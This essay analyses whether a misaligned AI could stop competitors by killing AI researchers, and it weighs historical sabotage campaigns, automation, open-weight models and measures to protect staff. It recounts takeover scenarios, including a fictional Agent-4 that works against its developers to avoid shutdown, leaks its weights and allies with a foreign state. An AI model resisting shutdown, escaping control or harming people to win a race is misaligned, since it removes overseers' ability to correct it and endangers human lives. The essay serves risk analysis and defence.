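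### Who has discussed the idea

Writers on AI takeover describe an AI's motive for stopping its rivals more often than they describe it killing researchers. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a superintelligent AI would eliminate its rivals before they became a threat, and that people might notice only that some advanced AI systems had failed for no clear reason. In that essay, the AI attacks other AI systems but not their makers.

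AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which three American companies begin 2027 within a month of each other in AI development, before the leader pulls ahead. In September the leader's newest model, Agent-4, begins working against its developers. It expects them to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and forms an alliance with China's leading model. It then leaks its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough hardware can run it. It never goes after researchers at rival companies, because killing them wouldn't get it the hardware and allies it needs.

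The closest discussion of killing AI researchers is about sabotage between states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country close to dominating the world through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage its projects, and that the threat of sabotage could keep all countries from racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The measures they discuss range from espionage to strikes on data centers and do not include killing researchers.

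In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ranks by severity what China might do to stop an American project. He places "frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers" between covert sabotage of data centers and missile strikes on them, and thinks China is much less likely to take the more severe steps. He estimates a chance of about 25 percent that threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months. That figure is the product of three guesses (70, 60 and 60 percent) and covers everything on his list, so it is weak evidence about assassination in particular.

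### Reaching every serious rival

To halt its rivals by removing their researchers, an AI would have to reach every serious competitor and keep them from replacing the people they lost. It would also have to stop the research that AI systems can carry on without people, and survive whatever governments did in response.

The historical campaigns were much easier because each targeted one country's program. Even so, Israel needed a stolen archive, months of surveillance and a large air attack to kill eleven weapons experts in one night and the days that followed. More than 10,000 researchers and engineers probably work on frontier AI, for competing companies in at least four countries. Disabling the leading company would mostly help the next one. At the start of the AI Futures scenario, the closest competitors are one month behind, so removing the leader's entire staff at that point would delay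 the frontier by about a month.

The attacker would also have to know who its rivals were. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises this problem for states that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. The threat deters only if states can see into those projects. This is easier while training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that requirement could change. Iran's hidden enrichment sites show how much a determined government can conceal, even from inspectors.

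Researchers who are frightened away might join a competitor. Physicists whom Germany dismissed in 1933 went on to work on three other bomb programs, and the people who left OpenAI in 2021 founded Anthropic.

### Keeping their positions empty

In *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (2025), Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that a few people matter a great deal. He notes that about 200 researchers were behind the Chinese company DeepSeek's breakthrough, and that about a quarter of them had spent time at American institutions. He infers that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by keeping those 50 from going home, though he does not recommend it. This assumes that DeepSeek could not have replaced them, but it may well have been able to, since the other 150 had reached the frontier without American training.

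AI companies are also used to absorbing new staff. Anthropic added more than 3,000 people in the year to September 2026, and a company growing that fast could probably replace a few dozen people if candidates were still willing to join.

AI researchers resemble the German engineers in Cairo more than the physicists in Tehran, because they can resign, they have other offers, and some have earned enough to stop working. A campaign of killings might therefore drive out many more people than it killed. Most of the scientists whom activists attacked over animal research kept working, but this is only partly reassuring because none of those attacks killed anyone. But governments would have much stronger reasons to protect frontier AI than Britain had to rescue Huntingdon Life Sciences, and China could forbid its researchers to quit.

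### Research without researchers

AI models can do part of the work of designing their successors, unlike uranium centrifuges, which kept spinning after their designers died but could not design better ones.

In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same team, the leading company runs 250,000 copies of its best model as programmers and researchers in June 2027. Removing all the human researchers at that point would slow research by 50 percent. But the AI systems have by then made algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more hardware) ten times as fast as people alone could, so at half speed the company would still improve its methods about five times as fast as with people alone. By that September in the scenario, the human staff can barely follow what the models are doing.

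These numbers are guesses, and the team has since moved its forecasts later. In the real world at the end of 2026, people still set priorities and supervise the work that AI leads, so a company that lost all its researchers would probably come close to a standstill. But each year of automation makes the attack less effective. The attack would probably also encourage automation, since a company that could not persuade people to come to work would have good reason to give their jobs to AI.

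### Surviving the response

Israel could risk provoking Iran because it had an air force, a powerful ally and a mostly supportive population. Attackers without such backing did worse. Arrests in Switzerland helped to end Mossad's campaign against German scientists in Egypt, and British police broke the movement against Huntingdon Life Sciences by imprisoning its leaders.

A misaligned AI would be more exposed than any of them, because it runs on hardware that people own and can switch off. In the AI Futures scenario, Agent-4 treats escaping alone as a last resort, because it would then have little computing power and no powerful allies. After it leaks its weights, the US government threatens trade restrictions against any government that runs it, and offers a share of American computing power to countries that let inspectors look for it. The story ends with a treaty that temporarily shuts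 down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing, which would also hurt an AI that wanted to be the only advanced system.

An AI that killed researchers might avoid blame for a while. Belgium never found Gerald Bull's killer, and many governments have left office without admitting to such operations. If researchers started dying, officials would probably suspect a rival state before an AI. That suspicion would be dangerous because the countries concerned have nuclear weapons. Delaney lists fear of escalation among the main reasons China might hold back from sabotage. An AI might not share that fear, though a war would threaten the power stations and data centers it depends on.

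States that sabotage each other can also make a deal. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would agree to limit its own in return for an American slowdown. People would have little reason to trust a similar promise from an AI that had killed their colleagues. In the AI Futures scenario, the competing AI systems can guarantee their bargain only by building a new system to enforce it and installing that system on most of the world's AI chips, which takes about a year.

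An AI that could remove thousands of researchers in several countries and withstand the response would already be powerful enough to stop its rivals in other ways. A weaker AI would need the tactic more but would also be more likely to lose everything by trying it.

### When a few months could be enough

The strongest argument that the tactic could work is that the attacker might only need to delay its rivals. Critics consider killing Iranian scientists inadequate because Iran could still build a bomb after a two-year delay, but in AI a lead of a few months might become permanent.

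The argument is that a small lead in AI can grow quickly, because AI systems that do AI research speed up the building of better ones. Delaney describes how a country might use such a lead to interfere with its competitors and build up an economic and then a military advantage. In *AI 2027*, American officials ask whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenseless against cyberattacks. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that if the United States were on track to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider drastic action, such as striking American data centers. Delaney objects that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to neutralize every nuclear weapon, so the country that came second might still be able to deter the winner.

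How much progress a company would lose depends on when its researchers were removed. Before AI has sped up its work much, losing all of them for three months would set it back about three months. At the stage *AI 2027* imagines for June 2027, the same loss would cut its speed from ten times the human pace to five, so over three months it would lose as much progress as people alone would make in 15 months. Later, when people contribute almost nothing, it would lose almost nothing. If the scenario is roughly right, researchers matter most during a middle period, when AI multiplies the value of their judgment without yet replacing it. That period might last only months, and nobody knows when it will begin or whether it already has.

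Tacit knowledge strengthens the argument. Relatively few people have supervised the training of a very large model, and they know things that papers leave out, such as which early warning signs mean that an expensive run is going wrong. The Fogbank case shows that an organization can have the finished product and the written recipe and still be unable to make more. If only a few dozen people at each company have this knowledge, an attacker might have to remove far fewer than 10,000.

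But this argument holds only if every close competitor loses its essential people at about the same time. Israel managed something like that within one country, after years of collecting information. If one competitor escaped, it would take the lead. The attacker would also have to be confident that its own progress would continue while governments looked for whoever was responsible.

### What would outlast the researchers

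Much of the knowledge is already public. Researchers at universities and many companies still publish their methods, and several companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Estimates of how far these models trail the best private ones agree fairly well:

| Source | Gap behind the best private models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
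| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The Mozilla figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and the British one from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models took to match scores that private models had already reached. He put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which open model is chosen. Mozilla promotes open models and has an interest in reporting a small gap, but the other estimates are similar.

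If every private developer had stopped work in December 2026, open developers would have matched them by about April 2027 at that pace, and could then have continued past them. Open developers learn from the leaders' papers and from the output of the leaders' models, so they might take longer without anyone to follow. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, so an attack on American companies alone would leave those models' developers untouched.

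Copies of an open model would also remain after the researchers who made it were removed. After A.Q. Khan's arrest, inspectors could not establish how many people had his electronic designs, and far more people have copies of a popular open model. Most of them could not run the largest models. Tom's Hardware reports that the files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended setup lists at least 64 specialized chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scores about 10 points below the top score on the index Mozilla used. But a government or a cloud company could easily run the full version of Kimi K3.

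Having a model doesn't mean knowing how to make the next one. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla counted came with the full recipe for its training data. Losing experienced researchers could therefore slow the development of new models for a while, even though existing ones would keep running. The existing models could help replacement researchers learn, which bombs did not do for new weapons designers.

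### Attacking computing power instead

Most writers on AI sabotage concentrate on computing power. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, which companies keep in large data centers that are hard to hide. Damaging these would slow both human and automated researchers, while removing people would leave the automated ones running. In *AI 2027*, a shortage of computing power limits progress once AI does most of the research. Delaney considers today's computing power centralized and fairly easy to sabotage, although developers could respond by moving underground or spreading training across many sites, which would take time and money. Past sabotage gives reason not to expect too much from this approach, since Iraq expanded its secret nuclear program after Israel bombed its reactor, and Iran's enrichment recovered from Stuxnet within about a year. An AI attacker would also be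 exposed to the consequences, because it needs the same chips and electricity as its rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the threat of such sabotage as a way for states to restrain each other, not as a way for one AI to get ahead.

### Protecting AI research

The measures that protected weapons programs would mostly protect AI research too, whoever the attacker was. Deputies help only if one attack cannot remove both them and the experts they would replace. Several of the Iranian scientists killed in June 2025 were natural replacements for one another. A company can reduce this risk by having people at different sites each supervise a large training run from beginning to end.

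Good records help, as long as somebody tests them. The people who first made Fogbank did not know that an impurity was essential, so they could not have written it down. A company would learn more about what its records leave out by having a team that did not train a model retrain it from the documents. Records are also a risk, because others can use them to identify researchers. Israel learned who had done Iran's weapons work from the archive that Iran kept to preserve it, so a company should guard its staff lists and project histories about as carefully as its model weights.

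Spreading teams across sites makes it harder to remove them all, and lets people at one site rebuild another's work. It also reduces the daily contact through which colleagues pass on tacit knowledge. Frazier describes a similar trade-off in protecting individuals, because moving them to one city would make them cheaper to guard but easier to find.

Frazier points out that laws and security systems already protect chips, data, algorithms and energy, while the people who build AI have little formal protection. He suggests voluntary help with relocation, subsidies for companies that protect their employees, and a channel for companies to share threats and travel plans with the FBI and other agencies. Witness protection in the United States costs a little more than $80,000 per person each year. At that rate, protecting 10,000 researchers would cost about $800 million a year. That equals eight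 of the $100 million signing bonuses that Sam Altman said Meta offered OpenAI's staff in 2025. Guarding people who keep their names and public lives would cost more, but most researchers would need far less than full protection.

Protecting researchers can also do harm. Iran's safe houses kept its scientists away from students and colleagues. In *AI 2027*, the government demands security clearances, and the leading company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics and employees sympathetic to AI safety. The United States lost Qian Xuesen to China through similar measures. Frazier mentions the Soviet geneticist Nikolai Vavilov and warns that an expert's own government can be more dangerous than its enemies. Frazier wants any protection program to be voluntary, fairly transparent and open to advice from civil liberties experts.

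If the attacker might be an AI, companies also need people who can work without it. A laboratory that replaced its lost researchers with more copies of a model could stay on schedule but have nobody left who would notice if the model was pursuing its own goals.
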